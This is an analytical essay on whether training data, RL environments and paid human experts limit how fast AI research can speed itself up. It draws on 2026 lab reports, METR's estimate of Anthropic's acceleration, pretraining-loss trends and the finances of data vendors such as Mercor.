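By 2025, newer data had cut the compute needed 12.0-fold and newer recipes had cut it 3.7-fold. Measured in doublings of efficiency, about two-thirds of the improvement came from data. This split is rough because the two gains don't seem to multiply, although *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes them as mostly independent. Multiplied, they would give a 44-fold improvement, but the 2025 recipe and data together improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over the six years.

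The results may also differ for frontier models. The largest of these training runs used 10^19 operations, a thousandth of the compute used for the 22B model in the rephrasing experiments. Small models have little capacity to waste on bad text, so careful filtering helps them more. Many changes to model design were meant to keep very large training runs stable and affordable, a benefit that small experiments don't measure.

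The choice of test also affects how datasets rank. Models trained on the Pile, which includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, scored well below models trained on the 2019 collection of ordinary web pages. The tests were mostly multiple-choice questions in everyday English, and much of the Pile's specialist material didn't help answer them. A test of coding or law might have reversed the result.

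MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* offers a rival explanation, that most of the past decade's efficiency gains came from innovations whose benefit grows with compute. Most of the innovations the researchers tested had small effects, which together made models less than ten times more efficient. Better data could have contributed more than the roughly threefold gain this account leaves unexplained, because the researchers measured how well models predict text, and better data could improve test scores much more than it improves prediction.

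*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that better algorithms had contributed about as much as extra compute to progress in image recognition. Those algorithms mostly let researchers use less compute, not less data. This is weak evidence against Davidson's hope that AI researchers will find much more sample-efficient methods, though nobody was aiming for the kind of efficiency he has in mind.

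The share due to data makes an enormous difference to any extrapolation. Suppose software efficiency triples each year, and data then stops improving while everything else continues as before:

| Share of past gains due to data | Yearly gain once data stops improving | Gain over five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.0-fold | 243-fold |
| One third | 2.1-fold | 39-fold |
| Two thirds | 1.4-fold | 6.2-fold |
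| Nine tenths | 1.1-fold | 1.7-fold |

Data kept improving through 2025, partly through better selection of web pages. Most of the collections in the experiment on Patel's website were different selections from Common Crawl, a public web archive. The archive has a limited number of good pages, so better selection can't improve data forever. The experiment didn't include synthetic text or material from human experts, so it can't show whether either could keep data improving after that.

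Greenblatt, who thinks better environments were part of the trend all along, pointed out to the researchers that automated researchers could have made many of these improvements. Automated researchers could train small models on different selections of text and keep whichever selection worked best. Automation might therefore speed up this kind of data progress considerably and use up the remaining stock sooner.

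### Fields where checking is cheap

If verifiers are the main constraint, AI should have improved fastest where a computer can check the work. Mathematics fits this prediction well. When Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest level of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since scored 97.6% on the revised tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

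In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made at least some progress on roughly 9% of them. A success rate that low is still very useful if someone can discard the failures with little effort. About 45% of the papers came with proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

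GPT-6 Astra did much worse on ordinary office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for the highest average, at 65%. In November, Hong reported that none of six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

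The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because one is a share of problems solved and the other is a share of the points in a marking scheme. Epoch's tasks also require a model to gather context and use several tools, while a benchmark problem usually comes with everything needed to solve it. Some of the gap could reflect how complicated the work is rather than how hard the results are to check.

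Another possible explanation is that mathematics has more data. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* attributes the strengths of language models to the data available for training them. Programmers have put about 28 million code repositories online, along with records of how the code changed and arguments about it. One Alibaba project gathered up to a trillion tokens of mathematical data, some of it synthetic. Scientific papers, by contrast, describe results but usually leave out the failed experiments, redesigns and discussions that led to them.

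That account is more compatible with the one about checking than it seems. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* itself notes that synthetic data could fill the gaps in mathematics because a computer can verify it, whereas testing a scientific claim often means running an experiment. Mathematics has so much data partly because it is easy to check.

Developers' priorities matter as well. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down by field the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 for mathematics but scored 164 for software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. Computers can check much of the work in both fields, so automatic checking alone can't explain why a different company leads in each.

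Epoch's own office tasks provide a second example. Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra on them, though the two models roughly tie on the general index. If the October and November scores are comparable, Anthropic's model also went from 65% to about 82% in a single version. People have to mark these tasks by hand, so slow checking evidently doesn't prevent fast improvement. It would still be useful to know whether Anthropic did this by paying more experts or by getting better AI feedback, because the two would have very different implications for an intelligence explosion.

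The effect of developers' priorities is hard to separate from the effect of checkable answers, because developers have good reason to concentrate on fields where their training methods work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of faster progress in three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models. Developers trained those models largely on problems with checkable answers, and one of the three measures consists entirely of mathematics benchmarks, so the acceleration could be weaker in work that is harder to score.

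### What the laboratories measure about their own research

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research is done by AI. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, covers tasks that researchers gave to AI agents. In October the agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

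How much time this saves depends on how quickly researchers can tell whether the agent succeeded. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours and has to be done from scratch whenever the agent fails. If checking takes five minutes, the researcher spends an average of 1.7 hours per task and works 1.8 times as fast as without the agent. If checking takes half an hour, the researcher works 1.4 times as fast. If it takes two hours, the researcher would be quicker working alone. Researchers therefore gain much more from handing over code with good tests than from handing over a plan for a new set of training tasks.

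OpenAI measures research output by lines of code changed, experiments run and a capability index. Extra experiments could include tests of machine-made data, but the totals don't show how much data or how many environments the agents produced, or whether any of the data or environments were good.

Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) said the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also said that overall progress would probably grow more slowly than its figures for code and experiments, because research has many other potential bottlenecks. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

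Anthropic gave a broader figure in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. It estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and AI judges often favour their own work. Even if the estimate is accurate, it combines tasks that are easy to specify with tasks that aren't. Deciding what a model should practise next requires judgement in choosing goals, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that large performance gaps persist when Claude has to use such judgement.

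In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The laboratory attributed an unusually strong result from one Gemini model to more compute and investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

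The situation may have changed in those few weeks, or the two statements may have used different standards. A laboratory can get a lot of help from AI without its capability index rising faster, if improvements are also getting harder to find.

### An outside estimate of the speed-up

All these companies have an interest in how fast they appear to be moving, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it released its estimate. The most useful check so far comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data.

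METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which was growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

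METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, which leaves better algorithms, data and environments. Whatever the mix, a shortage of data hadn't stopped Anthropic from roughly doubling its pace on well-specified tasks. The public figures are consistent with three explanations: Claude made more of the company's data, the company bought more from people, or it found improvements that didn't need new data.

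Anthropic may have redacted the evidence that would show whether automated AI research can remove data and environment bottlenecks. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the company redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that METR's analysis of bottlenecks was among the redactions. Readers therefore can't tell how carefully METR examined data as a bottleneck, or whether the forecasts it saw assumed a growing supply of human experts.

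Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in this project, has tried to work out how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in three steps:

- Training compute is growing no faster than before, so for overall progress to double, software efficiency has to improve two to three times as fast.
- Researchers need compute for experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and only labour gets a boost from AI, the boost has to be the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
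- Each new improvement is harder to find than the last, which raises the boost needed by now to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally put the boost at about 12 times, which seems to support the calculation, but the calculation leaves out data. Suppose that finding software improvements also required human-made data, that this data mattered as much as labour and compute, and that its supply had grown no faster than before. AI would then have had to multiply labour by the cube of the speed-up, or 8 to 27 times, even before allowing for harder problems. The staff's figure also fits that range, so the doubled pace can't show whether a lack of human data is already slowing research.

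Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reasons similarly about compute bottlenecks. He updated strongly towards AI soon automating AI research, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion afterwards. A doubling of the pace rules out the view that a lack of compute for experiments would cancel any gain from extra labour, but compute could still become a bottleneck somewhat later. The same goes for data, particularly if the difficulty starts only when developers pass the human-quality ceiling.

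Davidson also thinks part of the speed-up came from progress being easier for a while, for example because reinforcement learning was new and worked well. If so, some of the doubling would be a one-off gain that AI researchers couldn't count on repeating.

### The fall in pretraining loss

Benchmark scores reflect both pretraining and everything developers do afterwards. In November 2026, OpenAI released figures for pretraining alone. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that a modern model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that developers should track how well their models do this.

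The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, the developer looks up the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and then calculates

log-perplexity = −(average of ln *p*)

Lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would score 0.69. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of the figures, which the last column here converts back into a typical probability:

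| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Going from GPT-4's level to a loss of 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the old rate and would take less than one at the new rate.

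A sudden acceleration in compute growth is unlikely to explain a change that large. Over a short range, the loss falls by a roughly constant amount each time effective compute doubles. If effective compute had been growing fourfold a year, it would have to grow by 4^7, or about 16,000-fold, a year for the loss to fall seven times as fast.

But the older rate may be misleadingly slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. GPT-4.5, a larger model, had already reached about the same loss as the much later GPT-5.5. If OpenAI released models with fairly modest pretraining during those years and then scaled it up again, part of the acceleration came from catching up on pretraining.

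Better data could have contributed if OpenAI found better text, learned to write better synthetic text, or improved the mix of training data. Raschka mentions deciding how much code to include as an example of the unglamorous work behind such gains. The chart plots loss against date, so it doesn't show whether the improvement came from any of these or from better algorithms or larger models. Raschka would like to see the same results plotted against training compute, which would at least show how much of the improvement came from using more compute.

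The result would be less impressive if it came partly from training data that resembled the test set. OpenAI measured loss on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. A model trained on more code in a similar style would predict that code better, but wouldn't necessarily predict medical notes or legal arguments any better. AI agents now write a lot of OpenAI's code, and if the test set includes some of it, later models might also predict it better because their training data included similar AI-written code.

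The measurement has some weaknesses. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which affects the average, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for this. That change, in 2024, couldn't by itself explain a bend in 2026. The test set is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

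Even a real and general acceleration in pretraining would affect only part of the data problem, because models also need tasks and verifiers. GPT-6.2 Astra came after much of the fall in loss but still missed Epoch's staff standard on every task.

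## What developers pay for human data and environments

Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the company's bottlenecks, but some figures on AI companies' data spending are public. If developers need scarce human experts to make use of more compute, experts' rates should rise as developers get more compute, and their pay should take a growing share of training budgets. If AI can do the experts' work, both their rates and their share should fall.

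Total spending can rise in either case. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on compute and $10 million on experts, who work 100,000 hours at $100 an hour. Its compute budget then quadruples:

| | Compute | Expert hours | Price per hour | Spending on experts | Experts' share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts are scarce | $400 million | 400,000 | $150 | $60 million | 9% rises to 13% |
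| AI replaces much of their work | $400 million | 250,000 | $80 | $20 million | 9% falls to 5% |

Spending on experts doubles in the second row even though AI is replacing them. A growing market for human data is therefore weak evidence of a bottleneck. Prices are also hard to compare over time because the average price per task rises when developers switch from easy tasks to hard ones, even if each kind of task gets cheaper.

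Experts may be indispensable even if they receive a small share of spending. If a developer divides its budget well and experts get 5% of it, losing a tenth of their work should slow the developer about as much as losing 0.5% of the whole budget. Losing all of their work could slow it far more than losing 5% of the budget would, if nothing else can supply what the experts know.

### The vendors

DePue, a former laboratory researcher, estimated in July 2026 that vendors sell roughly $7 billion of data a year, excluding what developers produce themselves. DePue expects data collection to limit how fast AI can automate work. The market research firm Slator uses a wider definition of the market and puts it at $9.3 billion.

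DePue also expects developers to spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030. Spending would have to grow about 94% a year for four years to reach that from $7 billion. DePue doesn't break down the $7 billion and is openly optimistic about the companies that sell data, so both numbers are rough.

Mercor recruits lawyers, doctors, engineers and other specialists to produce training data and assess models' answers. Its revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to Zhidongxi's *The AI "data factory" behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by The Information based on a financial document it had obtained. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its experts.

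Mercor's growth rate is less clear. Zhidongxi reports that revenue in the first half of 2026 was 70% higher than a year earlier and exceeded revenue for the whole of 2025. If both are true, Mercor took in $361 million in the first half of 2025 and less than $253 million in the second. A fall of at least 30% seems unlikely for a company that investors valued at $10 billion that October. Zhidongxi may instead be comparing the first half of 2026 with the six months before it, in which case revenue grew at least 2.4-fold in a year.

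Mercor's sales in June 2026 were equivalent to $2 billion a year. If DePue's total is right, that was more than a quarter of the market, leaving about $5 billion for Scale AI, Surge AI, Turing, Handshake and many smaller vendors. Doubling Mercor's revenue for the half-year instead gives a share of only 18%. An estimate of the whole market could vary just as much depending on whether it uses the latest month or a longer period.

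The $614 million in revenue also includes the money that Mercor passes on to experts, as Dina (2026) points out in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*. Mercor kept only about $200 million. However, Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March, so the company's growth may understate how fast demand was rising.

In November, Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its valuation a year earlier. In the announcement, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), chief executive Brendan Foody argues that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models improve. Foody has an obvious interest in that argument, but investors backed the company.

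Investors' money is still poor evidence that AI won't replace experts. DePue calls data companies a bet that is "AGI long, ASI short", because by the time AI developers no longer need human data, superintelligent AI will probably have upended every other business too. An investor who accepts this can ignore the chance that AI replaces the experts, however high, because no other investment would do well in that case. Mercor also sells to ordinary companies that want to test and train their own AI agents, and its valuation partly reflects investors' hopes for that business.

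### What a task costs

Several of the 18 people Barber and Denain interviewed agreed that a single task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. A task can cost $20,000 if it involves especially complex software engineering, but this is rare. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter.

Prices for environments vary more. A basic copy of a website costs around $20,000, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, while one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. Chae and colleagues showed that a language model can copy a website for a few dollars, but a laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that many sellers use AI to produce buggy copies that are useless for training. If developers could get good copies that cheaply, they would have little reason to pay $300,000.

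Hourly pay varies with the kind of expert, but the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid researchers in one project gives a rough idea of how much expert time these prices cover. If a vendor passes on two-thirds of its revenue to its experts, as Mercor does, a $200 task pays for a little less than an hour of such a researcher's time, a $2,000 task for about nine hours, and the rare $20,000 task for about 89 hours, or more than two weeks of full-time work.

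Interviewees expected demand to move towards longer tasks that involve several applications. These probably take longer to write and check, so the price of a task could rise a lot even if experts' hourly pay didn't. The price would also rise faster than the task's value if models learned no more from a long task than from several short ones.

Exclusive rights to an environment cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones, according to two founders of environment companies. A vendor that could sell the same environment to five developers would want about five times the price to sell it to only one, so the premium doesn't necessarily mean that good environments are scarce.

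A developer pays for the compute to train on a task as well as for the task itself. Barber and Denain cite an estimate from Mechanize that training on one task takes about $2,400 of compute. A $200 task then costs $2,600 in total and a $2,000 task costs $4,400. The second is better value if the model learns at least 1.7 times as much from it.

Including compute also reduces the relative cost advantage of machine-built tasks. A $1,000 task written by an expert costs 125 times as much as an $8 task written by a model. Adding $2,400 of training compute to each brings the totals to $3,400 and $2,408, so the expert's task has to be only 41% more useful to justify its higher cost.

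| Compute used per task | Total cost with an $8 machine-built task | Total cost with a $1,000 expert-built task | How much more useful the expert's task must be |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $8 | $1,000 | 125 times |
| $240 | $248 | $1,240 | 5 times |
| $2,400 | $2,408 | $3,400 | 1.4 times |

This calculation helps Mechanize, which sells environments, and it depends heavily on Mechanize's own figure. That figure may also partly reflect a shortage of good tasks, because a developer with too few will probably have its model attempt each one more often, which raises the compute used per task. If good tasks became plentiful, compute per task would fall and cheap tasks would become more attractive.

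### Experts and quality control

Most of Barber and Denain's interviewees did not complain about a lack of experts. One founder said the difficulty was managing experts and checking their work, and that finding them "isn't that hard". Another said the company's revenue was limited only by the difficulty of producing more tasks of the required quality. Founders have a reason to describe their product as hard to make, but a researcher at one of the newer laboratories, which buy these tasks, made the same complaint.

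Mercor's figures also suggest that plenty of people are willing to do this work. Foody writes that the company's network has more than five million experts. Two-thirds of $614 million, split equally among them, is only $82 each for six months. At $150 an hour, the same money would pay for 2.7 million hours, the equivalent of about 2,700 people working full time for those six months. Even at $50 an hour, it would pay for the equivalent of only about 8,200 people, so most of the network must be doing little or no work.

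There can be many lawyers and engineers available but too few of the very best. Peter McIntyre of Trajectory Labs, for example, considers top red-teamers scarce. Interviewees also thought that writing good tasks takes an unusual combination of field knowledge, prompting skill, and a sense of how people really use the software. One suggested that a very heavy user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, might be better than an AI researcher at finding what models can't yet do.

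If quality control is the main limit, developers might spend a smaller share of their budgets on data than they would like, even if they badly need more of it. The price of reliable tasks should then rise, but Barber and Denain's interviews give prices from only one period, around the start of 2026, so they can't show whether it has.

### Data compared with compute

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. Epoch AI, also drawing on reports in The Information, estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for training and research in 2025 and $2.7 billion on compute for customers. One billion dollars is about 15% of that combined compute spending.

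The compute bill has since grown much larger, reaching $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra's company profile *Anthropic*, which draws on the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale. If Anthropic did spend $1 billion on environments, that was only about 5% of what it spent on compute. Anthropic may have raised its budget for environments, but keeping it at 15% of compute spending would have required about $2.8 billion in those nine months.

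Much of that compute serves customers instead of training models, which makes the share for environments look smaller. Research and development spending is a closer comparison, though it includes salaries. R&D World puts that spending at $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026. Half of the planned $1 billion would also be about 5% of it.

Vendors' sales give a second way to compare data with compute:

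| Payments for data | Compute spending in a similar period | Payments as a share of compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's planned environments, $1 billion over a year | Anthropic, January to September 2026: $18.8 billion | 5% |
| All model developers' payments to Mercor, first half of 2026: $559 million | Anthropic alone, first half of 2026: $8.9 billion | 6% |
| All vendors' sales, $7 billion a year | Anthropic at its first-half rate, plus OpenAI's expected training costs for 2026: $36.9 billion | 19% |

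The half-year figure for Anthropic comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The last two percentages are too high as estimates of what developers typically pay, because they compare sales to many customers with the compute spending of only one or two of them. Google, Meta and the Chinese developers also buy data, and including their compute spending would lower both percentages. Paid human data therefore probably costs developers well under a fifth of what they spend on compute.

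The financial accounts of two Chinese developers are consistent with this but don't narrow it much. Epoch AI divides their spending into compute, staff and everything else. The last category, which would include bought data as well as items such as marketing, equalled 26% of spending on research compute at Z.ai in the first half of 2025 and 61% at MiniMax in the first nine months. Neither company could therefore have spent as much on vendors' data as on research compute, whereas DePue expects developers to end up spending roughly equal amounts on the two.

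The trend matters more than the level, because the two hypotheses disagree about whether the share should rise or fall:

| | 2025 | 2026 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mercor's revenue, first half | $361 million, or less than $253 million | $614 million | 1.7-fold, or at least 2.4-fold |
| OpenAI's training costs, full year | Over $9 billion | Up to $19 billion | About 2.1-fold |
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure, first nine months | $4.4 billion | $18.8 billion | 4.3-fold |

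The OpenAI figures are the company's expectations, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*. Mercor's sales grew more slowly than these figures on one reading of Mercor's growth rate and faster on the other. Anthropic's compute grew much faster than Mercor's sales on the first reading, and probably on the second. But Anthropic's revenue also rose 13-fold over the period, so a lot of the new compute went to customers.

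Higher prices for compute explain some of Anthropic's increase. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company spent $5 billion on short-term compute contracts in the third quarter, and that these cost significantly more than its long-term ones. Its spending on compute therefore rose faster than the amount of compute it could use. Based on these figures, data's share could be falling slightly, constant or rising at some developers, though a steep rise looks unlikely.

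Spending on data would have to grow quickly to keep up with Anthropic's planned spending on compute. The company has signed contracts worth about $895 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure, and $69.8 billion of that falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. Spending 5% as much on environments over the same period would be about $3.5 billion, half of DePue's estimate for the whole market today.

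Some of these contracts run until 2045, while developers often buy environments by the quarter. A developer can safely predict that it will need chips, but the tasks it will need depend on what its next model gets wrong.

DePue's forecast implies that data will become much more expensive relative to compute. DePue argues that developers should invest equally in data and compute because the two are equally important. But equally important things can cost very different amounts, as tyres and fuel do for drivers. The Decoder reports that OpenAI expects training to cost nearly $440 billion by the end of the decade. If that is the total for 2026 to 2030, it averages about $88 billion a year for one developer, so even if the whole industry spent $100 billion a year on data, it would probably still spend much more on compute.

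### Signs that AI is replacing paid work

AI already appears to have replaced people in simple labelling, and developers now pay people for harder work that models can't yet do. DePue notes that the market is moving from unskilled labelling to expert workflows, live environments and difficult evaluations, while vendors' revenue keeps rising. The shift fits the experiments on AI feedback, in which a model's judgement cost less than a tenth as much as a person's.

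This pattern supports both sides. Developers still need experts at each stage, but the work they need them for keeps changing. If models eventually master the hardest part, the experts will have no work left to move on to. Spending could keep rising until shortly before that happens.

Some work that developers buy as human data may already be machine-made. A researcher at one of the newer laboratories told Barber and Denain that it was hard to be sure contractors weren't "just using LLMs". A contractor who does this replaces human work with compute, but the developer still pays the price of human work for material it could have generated itself for much less.

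Demand for mathematics tasks may be shrinking too, according to one interviewee. Another explained that these tasks are easy to create and don't improve other skills much. If so, falling spending on them reflects both lower production costs and lower value, and the lower costs support the view that AI can make its own data.

Foody writes that Mercor spends three times as much on inference (running AI models) as on employee salaries. Those salaries don't include the experts, who are contractors. If Mercor paid its employees $30 million in six months, inference would have cost $90 million, less than a quarter of the roughly $409 million that went to experts. AI is therefore doing much of the company's internal work, but the comparison doesn't show that it is replacing the experts.

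Mercor's profit forecasts are more suggestive. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as experts' pay, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. The company expects 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030, which would leave at most 44% of revenue for experts, down from about two-thirds. AI might be doing more of the work by then, but Mercor could also raise its margin by charging more or by selling the same data to several customers. The forecast comes from material for investors, so Mercor had an incentive to show rising margins.

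Mercor also told investors that developers of foundation models would provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030. Their spending need not fall for this to happen. They provide 91% of revenue now, and a third of revenue would equal that amount if the total grew 2.7-fold from the end of 2026, or about 29% a year. Mercor has a reason to predict a broader customer base, since investors worry about dependence on a few large AI companies.

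If payments for human data and environments stayed level while developers' compute spending doubled each year for four years, the ratio of those payments to compute spending would fall 16-fold. But Mercor appears to expect developers to keep buying. According to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, it plans to open an office in Asia next year and is looking for customers among Chinese model developers.

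In July, Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that had recreated hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise in. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, had personally invested in Deeptune before the purchase, so the deal may not reflect what environments are worth. But it fits a shift from paying people to judge each answer towards paying them to build environments that can score thousands of attempts. Developers can then get more training data from the same amount of expert work, without hiring more people.

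OpenAI's internal forecasts are a more direct sign that a developer expected to need less paid data. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* describes a forecast that OpenAI would spend $500 million on training data in one year and less in later years. The savings might come from synthetic data, but they could also come from signing fewer licences for books and news articles. OpenAI has since raised its compute projections more than once, so its plans for data may have changed too.

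### Work that developers do themselves

Vendors' revenue could fall even if the amount of human work doesn't, because developers are building more environments themselves. Barber and Denain's interviewees said developers do this to avoid paying vendors' profit margins, keep their training priorities secret, and use their own expertise in fields such as AI research. Developers also work with software companies such as Shopify and Stripe, which may help build environments around their own products. Estimates of the data market can easily miss this help.

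The omission matters most for a software intelligence explosion, because the people who know which tasks would make a model a better AI researcher are mostly salaried employees of the developers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $2.9 billion on staff and other non-compute costs in 2025. If a tenth of that went to people making data and environments, DePue's $7 billion would leave out $290 million of Anthropic's spending. If AI agents later took over that work, the researchers would probably move to other projects, and Anthropic's spending on salaries might not change.
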